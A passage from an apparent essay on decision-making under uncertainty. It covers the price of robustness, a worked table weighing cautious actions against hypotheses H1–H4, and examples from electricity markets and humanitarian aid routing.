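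Guarantees also require a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab derived a limit on how far a selected answer could be overrated, given two outside measures whose errors are unrelated. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs. A designer can more realistically hope to catch large shared errors on the few actions the system is about to take.

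### The price of caution

Engineers who plan for bad scenarios call the performance they give up in the expected scenario the price of robustness. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) credits the idea to Bertsimas and Sim. To decide whether to accept this loss, a designer also needs to know what she gains when the expected scenario turns out to be wrong. In the running example, without H4, each step towards caution has these effects.

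| Change of action | If H1 is right | If H2 is right | If H3 is right | Worthwhile if the credence on H3 is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A to B | −40 | +10 | +180 | 0.115 |
| From B to C | −30 | −20 | +40 | 0.4 |
| From C to D | −30 | −30 | −20 | Never |

The last column assumes that H1 stays twice as probable as H2. If H3 is wrong, moving from A to B loses 23 points on average, and moving from B to C loses another 27. But if H3 is right, the first move saves more than four times as many points as the second. A designer who wants some protection should probably move from A to B, but think hard before moving to C.

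Electricity markets show a similar pattern. *Revisiting the use of Robust Optimization for optimal energy offering* (2016) studied power producers who must commit to offers before they know the price in each of 24 hours. The planner chooses how many hours to protect against the worst price. Protecting one to four hours earned the most in every case, while protecting all 24 reduced the larger producers' profit by several million in most cases, and by up to 12 million. *Robust Procurement Planning for Community Choice Aggregators* (2026) examined organizations that buy electricity for local communities and found that moderate protection added little to the planned cost. Each further increase in protection raised the cost by less, because most of the exposure to bad prices was already covered.

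Despite these results, mild caution can sometimes mean a large loss. *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization* (2026), a tutorial on delivering humanitarian aid, explains that the size of the loss depends on the alternatives. Avoiding a vulnerable road adds little distance if a second route is nearly as short as the best one, but a lot if the only other route is a long detour. The tutorial recommends always calculating the loss. In the running example, B is a cautious option with a small loss. Without B, the smallest cautious step would be from A to C, which loses 70 points if H1 is right and is worthwhile only if the credence on H3 is above about 0.185.

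The calculation also shows the collapse into inaction. With H4 in the table and ε = 0.1, the mixture switches from B to doing nothing, which gives up about 49 points of expected value to avoid an expected loss of 1 point. The switch would be worthwhile only if the credence on H4 were above about 4.7%, nearly fifty times what the designer gave it.

Logs from a working system are a poor substitute for this calculation. If H1 is right for most users, the logs will show the points that B gives up compared with A, but not the disasters that the system avoided. A team that judges caution by its logs will therefore tend to conclude that it had no benefit.
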